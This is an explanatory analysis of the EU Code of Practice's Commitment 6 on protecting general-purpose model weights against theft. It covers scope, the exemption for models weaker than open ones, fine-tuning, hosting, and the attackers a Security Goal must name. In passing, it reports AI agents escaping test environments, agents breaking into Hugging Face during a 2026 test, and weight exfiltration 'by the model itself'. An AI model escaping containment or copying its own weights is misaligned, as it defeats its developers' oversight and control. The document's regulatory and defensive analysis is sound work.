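# Security of model weights under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

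## Why the EU asks developers to protect model weights

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models can follow to show that they comply with European Union (EU) law. A general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many different kinds of task. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of such models. The chapter on safety and security is relevant only to a "small number of providers of the most advanced models", according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that accept Commitment 6 of that chapter promise to guard those models, and above all their weights, against theft, leaks and hostile insiders.

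Model weights ("model parameters" in the Code) are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them. They start out close to random, and the training program adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data. Once training is over, the weights contain nearly everything the developer has paid for, since the program that runs them is short by comparison and, for many models, something close to it is public. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough of the right chips can therefore run the model or alter it by training it further. The weights are stored as files, so a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, and the developer may not notice the theft.

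### What a thief gains

Most users of an advanced model never have access to its weights. They send requests to the developer's servers through a chat window or an application programming interface (API, a channel through which other software sends requests) and get answers back. Many of the model's safeguards depend on this arrangement. In Measure 5.1 of the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, gives examples of safety mitigations: the developer can monitor and filter the model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, and initially limit API access to vetted users.

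Nearly all of these safeguards fail once the weights are stolen. The filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, and a thief who runs the weights on other machines has no reason to install them. Vetting fails because the thief never applies for access, and the developer cannot monitor requests it never sees. Refusals come from training, so they remain in the stolen weights, but further training can weaken or remove them. Samwald and colleagues list "fine-tuning attacks" (short rounds of extra training that strip out safe behaviour) among the pressures that safety mitigations have to withstand. Filtering the training data is probably the most durable safeguard on their list, because a model cannot easily provide information it never learned, though a thief can try to supply the missing material through further training.

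The developer also cannot undo the theft. Under Measure 4.2 of the chapter, a company whose model turns out to carry unacceptable risk has to restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. If the model runs on the company's own servers, this can be as simple as switching off access. The company cannot switch off a stolen copy, and the thief can duplicate it or pass it on. Samwald and colleagues list features that contribute to a risk being systemic, including harm that is "difficult or impossible to reverse" and the ability of a few actors to cause damage out of proportion to their number. Theft of weights has both features. Their list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's vulnerability to leakage or theft, the adversarial removal of its guardrails, and poor security of the infrastructure around it.

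The harm from stolen weights depends on what the model can do. The chapter requires every signatory to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. If a model is of little use for any of these, its theft mostly harms the developer. A rival might do the developer great commercial damage by selling a cheap service that runs on the stolen weights, but Commitment 6 does not address that damage because its stated purpose is to keep systemic risks acceptable. For the same reason, the EU places the duty on the most capable models and leaves ordinary ones to general security law and their owners' self-interest.

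### The duty in the AI Act

The obligation comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though the Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* notes that this threshold is under review.

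Article 55 of the AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Article 55(1)(d) also requires them to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not define "adequate" or mention weights.

The recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law before its articles begin, give more detail. They create no duties of their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Recital 115 lists what providers should consider: accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and model theft. It adds that providers could achieve protection by securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" through operational security, cybersecurity policies, technical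 solutions, and both digital and physical access controls. The wording is soft ("could be facilitated"), and the controls need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. However, the recital makes the legal concern with weights explicit, and it covers accidents, such as a careless upload by an employee, as well as theft.

Under Recital 114, in the same European Commission online text, providers must adequately protect a model whether they offer it on its own or embed it in a system or product. A company that sells only a chatbot built on its model therefore has the same duty. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) supports this reading, since it treats a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system on the market as having placed the model on the market too.

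The legislators did not specify how much protection is adequate, or against whom. A provider could read "adequate" as meaning ordinary corporate security or something close to military network security. The Code is intended partly to narrow that range.

### What a signature secures

Article 55 allows providers to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, and it has a stronger legal effect than the Code. Under the AI Act, a provider that complies with such a standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities presume it has met the obligations the standard covers. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption, and Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.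 The French law firm UGGC Avocats overstated the Code's effect in *AI Act* (2025), its commentary on the Code, when it wrote that adherence should bring a "presumption of compliance".

Signing the Code has practical benefits. The Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and will trust them more because they are open about their measures. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for the obligations that chapter covers.

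The same FAQ gives signatories leeway on timing, with security as its example. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, accepts that they may need time to put the cybersecurity measures of Commitment 6 in place. If a company falls short just after signing, the Office will not necessarily treat it as having broken its commitments, and will assume good faith and offer to work with it. This is reasonable, since a company cannot rebuild its data centres in a few weeks. But the FAQ sets no end date for this leeway, so a signature from the summer of 2025 was more evidence of intent than of finished defences. Signatories may also withdraw from the Code at any time, though the duty in Article 55 still applies to them if they do.

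### Who has signed and who has not

In early September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. The total was lower than the roughly 26 first signatories that Euronews reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

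The number 21 is a poor guide to how many companies have taken on Commitment 6, because the list does not show which of them accepted the Safety and Security Chapter. The European Commission treats that chapter as optional for companies that neither develop nor plan to develop a model with systemic risk, and several companies on the list are small firms far from the 10^25 threshold. A better indication comes from the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which states that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing the Code.

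Meta is the best-known exception. According to UGGC Avocats, it announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code was published, that it would not sign. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also lists the large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and none of them was on the Commission's list in September 2026.

A company that does not sign the Code is still bound by Article 55. It must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The Commission expects such a company to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's measures. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about what it does. The Code therefore serves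 as a standard for comparison even for companies that refused it. Meta, for example, may protect its weights in its own way, but it should expect to have to argue that its measures are as good as the Code's.

### When the duties apply

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, under Article 113(b) of the Act. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before that day. Agence Europe explained in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* that the extension was meant to give suppliers time to adapt their models.

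The Commission gained the power to enforce later, on 2 August 2026. For the year before that, providers had to comply, but the Commission could not penalise them. The AI Office spent that year collecting information and holding what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". It intends to continue these and to use its new powers, including fines, where talks are not enough. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed some deadlines in 2026, but the postponements listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category. By November 2026 the AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, as the Portuguese newspaper ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes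 com IA* (2026).

### Commitment 6 in outline

Signatories of the Safety and Security Chapter commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure "along the entire model lifecycle", so that the systemic risks from unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft stay acceptable. Each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk in its Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 4.2, it may keep developing, offering or using a model only if the risks meet those criteria. Measure 6.1 requires it to define a Security Goal, which states the attackers its defences are meant to stop. Measure 6.2 requires defences that meet this goal, including those in Appendix 4. A signatory may replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the defences in as the model grows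 more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already public, and the duty ends once the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

In Recital 115, the legislators asked for protection along the entire lifecycle only "if appropriate". Samwald and colleagues left that qualification out of Commitment 6, and they count development before release as part of the lifecycle. Protection before release matters because a company's newest and strongest model is on its servers before any customer can use it, and a well-informed thief would want that model.

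It is disputed whether the Act itself protects unreleased models. Punto Informatico, in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, reported that some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this view, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in 2026. If the same reasoning holds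 for theft, the Act would begin to apply to a stolen, unreleased model only when the copy had effects in the EU, which would be too late to prevent the theft. The promise in Commitment 6 may therefore be a firmer basis than the Act for protecting models still in development.

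## Which models are covered, and what open release or fine-tuning changes

Commitment 6 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The duty runs from development until the public can download the weights or the signatory has securely deleted them, and it is fairly easy to tell when it starts and ends. Models are exempt if their capabilities "are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can already download. This exemption is much harder to apply, partly because the Code does not define "inferior".

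### From the training run to deletion

The Code does not specify when a model's lifecycle begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place the start at the large pre-training run, the main run on a large body of data that gives a model its general abilities. Smaller experimental runs before it are excluded. Anything the provider later does to the model, such as fine-tuning it or distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it), is part of the same lifecycle. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance.

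Signatories should know well in advance that a model will need protection. Companies allocate computing power before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total before they start and to notify the Commission within two weeks if it will exceed 10^25 operations. A signatory must then finalise its Framework within four weeks of notifying. So at least a high-level security plan should exist while the model is still in training, even if the signatory phases in the defences later.

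When a company notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The company has to prove this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and the duties for that class apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, so a company cannot leave the class by showing how well it guards the weights.

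A model kept in-house can also be in scope. The Commission regards a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that the company uses to answer customers' emails would probably qualify. A model that only helps researchers design its successor is a less clear case.

A company must keep securing a model's weights after public release if it offers the model through an API and keeps the weights secret. It must also keep securing them after retiring the model if it keeps the files, although its duty to monitor the model's use ends at retirement. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) is therefore too loose when it describes the security controls as lasting until the model is "either publicly released or decommissioned". The Code does not define secure deletion, but deletion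 should include backups and copies held by others, because a thief needs only one surviving copy.

The text also does not specify who has to publish the weights. If a thief posts them on a file-sharing network, the literal condition for ending the duty is met, and the developer has little left to protect in that version. But the leak is no reason to stop guarding any other versions of the model that are still secret.

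### What counts as inferior

The exemption exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a better one. It applies only to Commitment 6, so a signatory with an exempt model must still assess the model's risks, including those from theft, and keep them acceptable. Article 55 of the AI Act contains no such exemption, so the signatory must also provide "adequate" cybersecurity, though ordinary corporate security might be adequate for such a model.

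A company could compare capabilities by averaging scores across many benchmarks, by requiring the open model to be better at everything, or by looking only at the capabilities behind systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same two models.

Appendix 2 of the chapter has stricter rules for comparing models. It lets a signatory skip some assessment work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the signatory must make this comparison separately for each systemic risk. The model's scores on relevant benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, and the signatory must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. It must also justify its conclusion in the Model Report,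 which it gives the AI Office for each model. Commitment 6 has none of these conditions. Under it, a signatory can apparently decide on its own that a model is exempt, and may only have to explain why if the AI Office asks.

The most defensible reading is based on dangerous capabilities. The chapter's recitals state that all commitments should be interpreted in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A model should then be exempt only if an open model is better than it in every capability that matters for those risks. The wording also calls for a single better open model, so a signatory should not cite one open model for chemistry and another for hacking, even though a thief could download both.

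Under the glossary, "model" means a single version in comparisons between models, including the one in Commitment 6. A company may have a public version that refuses dangerous requests and an internal version without the refusals, which it uses for testing. The public version might score below an open model on questions about pathogens only because it declines to answer. The company could then treat the public version as exempt while fully protecting the internal one. This would be a mistake, since a thief could remove the refusals with further training and recover most of the capability. When signatories evaluate models for systemic risk, Appendix 3.2 requires them to try at least as hard as likely misusers to draw out what a model can do. It would make sense to do the same when comparing models under Commitment 6.

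Some versions of a model run on the same weights and differ only in the tools they can use, such as a web browser or a code editor. Exempting one of these versions makes no difference to security, because the weights need protection as long as any version that uses them does. Assessing versions separately does make sense for a model in training. An early snapshot may be much weaker than the best open model, and the company could reasonably treat it as exempt until a later snapshot matches that model.

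### How long a frontier model stays covered

According to *Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, the most capable open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson published this estimate on 29 May 2026. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months and about 7 points.

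OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. If the average lag held, an open model would probably have matched it around late August 2026. If "inferior" is judged by overall scores, OpenAI's duty to protect GPT-5.5 under Commitment 6 could have lapsed soon after. OpenAI would then have had to guard the weights during training and for a little over four months after release.

That date is very uncertain, as a few scores from Epoch AI's table show. Both Kimi models come from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

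| Model | Released | Weights | Score | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | Open | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 | 155.4 to 165.8 |

Moonshot's models took more than eight months to overtake GPT-5, about twice the average lag. The confidence intervals for GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap almost entirely, so Kimi K2.6 may not be the better model. Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover. An open model that started 8 points behind GPT-5.5 and improved at OpenAI's pace would not catch up until January 2027.

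Other measures suggest a shorter wait. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The strongest closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, still led GLM-5.2 by 60 points to 51. A match would not be enough to exempt GPT-5.4, which would have to be worse than GLM-5.2. A signatory cannot tell from a single index when its duty ends, and would be unwise to relax its security as soon as an open model scores slightly higher.

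A model may fall behind overall and still lead in one dangerous capability, because the lag varies between skills. On a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind. Suppose a closed model loses its overall lead after five months but is still better than any open model at finding software flaws. If the signatory compares average performance, it can drop the protections of Commitment 6 while criminals still have a good reason to steal the weights. If it compares dangerous capabilities, the duty continues until an open model is as good at finding software flaws too. The second approach fits the purpose of the commitment much better, but a signatory that prefers the first can point to the lack of any definition.

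For companies at the frontier, the exemption will probably save little money, because they must still protect the newer models stored in the same data centres. It matters more for companies whose best model already trails open ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is an example. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it was trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold for systemic risk. Alibaba released it in September 2025 without publishing the weights, and it scored 144.9, slightly below the 145.8 of an open model that Alibaba had published in July. Alibaba has not signed the Code, but if it had, it could have argued that Qwen3-Max was exempt from the day it came out.

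The glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so the open model in this example would also need to have systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's open model took 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and its estimates for Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 are similar. All are below 10^25. On a literal reading, several of the best open models might not count, and the exemption would rarely apply. The AI Office is unlikely to insist on this reading, since a thief can download an open model whatever its legal class.

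### Guarding weights until release day

Developers that plan to publish a systemic-risk model's weights still have to protect them first. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, mainly documentation and appointing an EU representative, but the European Commission confirms that systemic-risk models do not qualify. Commitment 6 therefore applies in full until release day, unless a better open model already exists.

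A developer that plans to release a model's weights openly still has reason to protect them until then. It may not have finished testing the model, and the results could persuade it to delay or cancel the release. An early leak would take that choice away. The developer may also have versions it never intends to publish, such as one that does not refuse requests, and it must keep protecting those after it releases the safer version.

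The decision to publish a model's weights falls under the risk-acceptance rule in Measure 4.2. A signatory cannot recall published weights, just as it cannot recall stolen ones, so its judgement that the risks are acceptable has to hold for every later use of the model, including by people who remove the safeguards. Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment and for ways around its safeguards. Both are greater concerns for open weights because anyone can train them further.

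Measure 5.1 gives staged access as one example of a more cautious path, in which a company withholds the weights at first and widens access as it learns how people use the model. This gives the company time to find problems while it can still act on them, and the weights remain protected under Commitment 6 in the meantime. However, staged access is only an example, and because signatories set their own risk criteria, two companies with similar models could reach opposite decisions about publishing them.

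A signatory's closed model also becomes exempt from the duty to secure its weights if any developer releases a better open model, even one that has not signed the Code or assessed the risks as the Code requires. DeepSeek, for example, has not signed, but a strong enough open model from DeepSeek could end the duty for weaker closed models in Europe and the United States. This is reasonable as far as theft is concerned, because the better model is already available to everyone. However, it makes the protection the Code secures depend partly on companies that never accepted it.

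Commitment 6 depends only on whether the public can download the weights, whatever the licence. By contrast, for the open-source exemptions in the AI Act, the European Commission requires a licence that lets people freely use, modify and share the model, and rejects licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. The Code does not settle the borderline case of a developer that checks the identity of every downloader.

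### When fine-tuning creates a new duty

Other companies can modify a model once its weights are public. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 operations. Under this test, a company that modified a model of that size would become the provider of the modified version only if it used more than 2.2 × 10^25 operations on the changes.

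When a company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22), because 10^23 is its indicative threshold for calling a model general-purpose. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10^23 as the current figure in July 2026.

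A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass the test becomes the provider of a new systemic-risk model. It must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including the cybersecurity duty. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks. If the original model did not have systemic risk, the new one has it only if it meets the usual conditions, for instance if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.

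However, the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the result is. A short round of well-chosen training can remove a model's refusals or make it much better at one harmful task. A company that does this to an open model using one percent of the original compute would not normally be a provider, so neither Article 55 nor Commitment 6 would require it to secure the modified model. The Commission has some room to act, because its one-third threshold is only indicative and it promises to assess cases individually. But it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it tells developers in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make them providers.

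If a modifier becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model and has signed the chapter, it must protect the new weights unless a better model is available for download. The comparison includes the original open model. A successfully modified version is probably better than the original, at least at some tasks, and needs protection until the modifier publishes or deletes it.

It is less clear whether the duty applies when the original developer improves its own open model and keeps the new weights private. The Commission treats all of the developer's later work as part of the same model, which could suggest that the first publication ended the duty permanently. A company could then publish a weak version and leave a much stronger one unprotected. The glossary supports a stricter reading because it allows "model" to refer to whichever version is relevant in the context. Under that reading,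 the new version would need protection if no downloadable model is better.

A company that fine-tunes a model can store its changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, instead of producing a complete new set of weights. It then combines the adapter with the original weights when it runs the model. If the original weights are public, only the adapter is secret. Appendix 4 refers only to "model parameters", but an adapter consists of parameters too, so the company should protect it in the same way.

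### Copies with cloud hosts and customers

The developer of a closed model may offer it through another company's cloud or copy it onto a customer's servers. The European Commission counts both as placing the model on the market. The duty to protect the weights still applies in both cases because the public cannot download them.

A developer remains responsible for its model when another company hosts it. In the Commission's examples, a company that uploads its model to someone else's online repository is the provider, and the repository's operator is not. If a company has a contractor build a model and then markets it, the company is the provider, although the contractor held the weights first. Signatories promise to protect "their models and their physical infrastructure". A cloud host's servers are not the signatory's infrastructure, but the model is still the signatory's, and Appendix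 4.2 requires the signatory to keep track of stored copies of the weights across all devices and locations.

A signatory therefore has to secure these copies through contracts, for example by requiring the host or customer to adopt the defences it would use itself. The recitals say it is important to cooperate with licensees and with companies that modify or integrate a model, but they impose no security duty on them. This is a weak point, because a thief can choose the least protected copy. The large cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, but their commitment covers their own models and does not clearly extend to models they host for others.

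Customers can often fine-tune a closed model through an API without receiving the weights. The customer chooses the training data, and the developer's servers produce and store the modified weights. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. That factor suggests that the modifier is the developer, which is also the only party able to protect the weights.

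If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes its model from the EU market, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, the second company becomes the provider. If it received the weights privately, it would also become responsible for keeping them secure, even though it did not train the model and may have little experience protecting one.

### Training methods and code

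Besides model weights, a rival or a state could steal a company's training code, unpublished methods and experimental results to help it build a comparable model. Recital 115 of the AI Act mentions algorithms and data sets alongside weights, but the specific protections in the Code's Appendix 4 concentrate on "unreleased model parameters". This term includes the weights of a model sold through an API, as long as the developer has not published them. An earlier draft of the Code also dealt with algorithmic insights.

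The phrase "associated assets" appears only once in the final chapter, in the glossary, where Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration of model weights as access to, or transfer of, "weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. They do not explain which assets they mean. The definition matters mainly for incident reports, because Measure 9.3 requires a signatory to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving its model, including exfiltration, within five days. A signatory may therefore sometimes have to report the theft of training code, although Appendix 4 contains no measure specifically for keeping that code secret.

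Training code and methods get some protection. Appendix 4.1 requires general measures such as multi-factor authentication, phishing email filters and regular software updates, which make it harder to break into any part of a company's network. Appendix 4.4 requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering in order to prevent sabotage, but this does not stop anyone from copying the data. The tighter controls, such as the register of copies and the encryption requirements, apply only to weights.

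It makes sense to protect weights before methods because a thief can run stolen weights almost immediately, but needs chips, data and probably months of work to turn a stolen method into a model. Weights are also easier to guard, since they are large files in known places, whereas employees remember methods and can take them to a new job.

Methods can still be very valuable. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 scored less than 2 points below GPT-5 with about one eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, but better methods probably account for part of the difference in compute. Stolen weights also lose value as newer models appear, whereas a thief can use a stolen method to help develop later models.

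Signatories may need to go further than Appendix 4. Measure 6.2 requires appropriate defences "including" those in the appendix, and the glossary defines that word as introducing a minimum. But the Security Goal describes attackers and does not have to list the assets they might want, so a signatory can state a demanding goal and apply it only to weights. If the signatory's training methods were stolen, the AI Office could still ask, citing Recital 115, whether the signatory's security was adequate under Article 55, but the Code contains no specific standard for deciding this.

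## Which attackers the defences must stop

The attackers a signatory names in its Security Goal under Measure 6.1 largely determine how strong its defences must be. A signatory that names only criminals and insiders can therefore comply with weaker security than one that also names foreign intelligence services.

A signatory deciding which attackers to defend against must consider "at least the current and expected capabilities" of its models. A more capable model is worth more to a thief, so it attracts attackers with more money and skill. Attackers may also become a greater threat to a company by getting hacking help from its own chatbot. The words "at least" allow the signatory to consider other factors too, such as earlier break-ins at the company.

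Measure 6.1 refers to "models" in the plural, so a signatory can apparently write one goal for the whole company. A single goal makes sense if the company keeps all its weights in the same data centres and the goal is strict enough for the most dangerous model there.

### The minimum every signatory must name

Measure 6.1 lists the attackers as "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors". The list follows the word "including", which in this chapter introduces a minimum. A signatory must therefore cover both outside criminals and insiders (staff, infiltrators and AI models with access to sensitive resources).

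This minimum does not drop for a less capable model, unless a better open model exempts it from Commitment 6 altogether. Small companies may write less detailed Model Reports, but they must meet the same minimum under Commitment 6. The drafters may not have expected the rules to affect many small companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a non-profit's online copy of the text, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Google can afford to defend itself against a professional gang, but a start-up that has only just crossed the threshold might find it hard.

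The glossary defines non-state external threats by the attackers' skill, time, money, infrastructure and access. This definition closely follows one of the attacker categories of RAND, a US research organisation.

The attackers have to be "roughly comparable" to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals. This is a test of ability, so three people whose AI tools let them do the work of ten could meet it. As such tools improve, more groups will reach this level.

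These attackers spend several months on the operation, long enough to study the staff, send many rounds of phishing emails and wait for someone to discover a new software flaw. A company that takes six weeks to install security updates would give them several chances to break in.

The attackers' total budget for the operation is up to EUR 1 million. If ten people work for six months, that comes to about EUR 16,700 per person per month. A gang that pays good wages would have little left for bribes or for buying secret software flaws, but a gang that works for a share of the proceeds could spend nearly the whole budget on them. The definition does not specify whether the budget includes wages, so a careful signatory would plan for the gang that pays none.

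The attackers also start with "major pre-existing cyberattack infrastructure". The glossary does not define this phrase, but it presumably means resources such as servers for controlling malware and hacked computers that hide where an attack comes from. Since the gang already has these, their cost probably does not count towards the million, and it is better equipped than its budget alone would allow.

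Finally, the attackers start with no access to the company, but they may gain it later, for example by getting a member hired. They then count as insider threats, because the definition includes industrial spies who have infiltrated their target. A signatory therefore has to plan for this route as well.

Government hackers fall outside the definition of non-state external threats, however small their team. Defences that stop a criminal gang would probably also stop a state team with the same resources, but not necessarily a larger one. Criminals with larger budgets than the definition allows also fall outside it. If a ransomware gang were willing to spend EUR 3 million on stealing a model, Measure 6.1 would cover it only as an "other expected" attacker.

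### Whether a signatory must name states

States are the most important group that "other expected threat actors" could cover. The glossary does not define the phrase, and it is unclear whose expectation counts. On a strict reading, a company that has good reason to expect a state attack must name states in its goal. On a looser reading, the company decides which attackers it expects, and the AI Office cannot add to its list.

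The wording of Measure 6.1 gives the strict reading some support. Expected attackers are on the list of minimum contents, so including them is as compulsory as including criminals and insiders. Since the defined outside attacker is non-state, states are the obvious remaining group. Listing expected attackers would add little if a company could ignore attackers it had good reason to expect.

The recital on interpretation supports the same reading. It calls for "purposive interpretation focused on systemic risk assessment and mitigation", and a stolen model can cause large-scale harm whoever steals it. Appendix 1.3.3 also lists the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the possible sources of systemic risk. A company that identifies a capable and motivated state in its risk assessment would struggle to explain why it did not expect that state to attack.

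The looser reading also has a basis in the text. Measure 6.1 leaves signatories to "define" the goal. Samwald and colleagues chose "expected" here, although elsewhere in the chapter they use "reasonably foreseeable", which sets a standard that outsiders can check. They also did not list states by name.

A company might also cite the recital on proportionality, because defending against a state is expensive and slows researchers' daily work. However, the recital calls for measures proportionate to the systemic risks and does not mention cost. It supports weaker defences if the company's model is only slightly dangerous, but stronger ones if the model could help to attack a power grid.

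A further, practical objection to the strict reading is that companies may be unable to stop the strongest states. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses RAND's scale of security levels (SL1 to SL5). It notes that security measures for SL4 and above, the levels aimed at state attackers, "have not yet been developed". A company that named every state would then be answerable to the AI Office for defences that do not exist. But the strict reading does not require this, because a goal can name state attackers up to a certain strength, and the company can deal with the remaining risk when it judges whether the overall risk is acceptable.

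The strict reading is better where a company's own documents record the expectation. This could happen with METR's template, which includes an example scenario in which "a top state cyberattacker" steals a model and uses it to speed up AI research. For models that can automate such research, the template requires SL3 "or higher", and METR describes SL3 as preventing theft by "most malicious attackers". METR offers both passages as illustrations and warns that its example defences may be insufficient. A signatory that copied both passages unchanged would have foreseen theft by a state but set a goal that did not clearly cover it.

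The text gives much less support for requiring a company to name an attacker that it sincerely does not expect. This creates a bad incentive, because a company that writes frankly about state threats takes on a heavier duty than one that avoids the subject.

The AI Office could settle the question, since signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Office to provide ongoing guidance as AI develops. The Office also meets signatories in a taskforce, which on 17 July 2026 discussed how to implement the safety and security measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

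The Office can also question companies individually. In late August 2026 it sent its first binding requests for information, some of which concerned the protection of models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology and security, later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with inadequate security can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Signatories may therefore have to justify which attackers they chose to defend against.

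### How the goal follows a model's capabilities

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define risk tiers for each of the four risks that they must all consider. The tiers are measurable levels of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Under Measure 1.1, the signatory also describes in its Framework, in broad terms, the safety and security mitigations it would need at each tier. Measure 1.1 does not explicitly require a separate Security Goal for each tier, but METR's template calls for one, and it is hard to decide which defences a tier needs without deciding which attackers they should stop.

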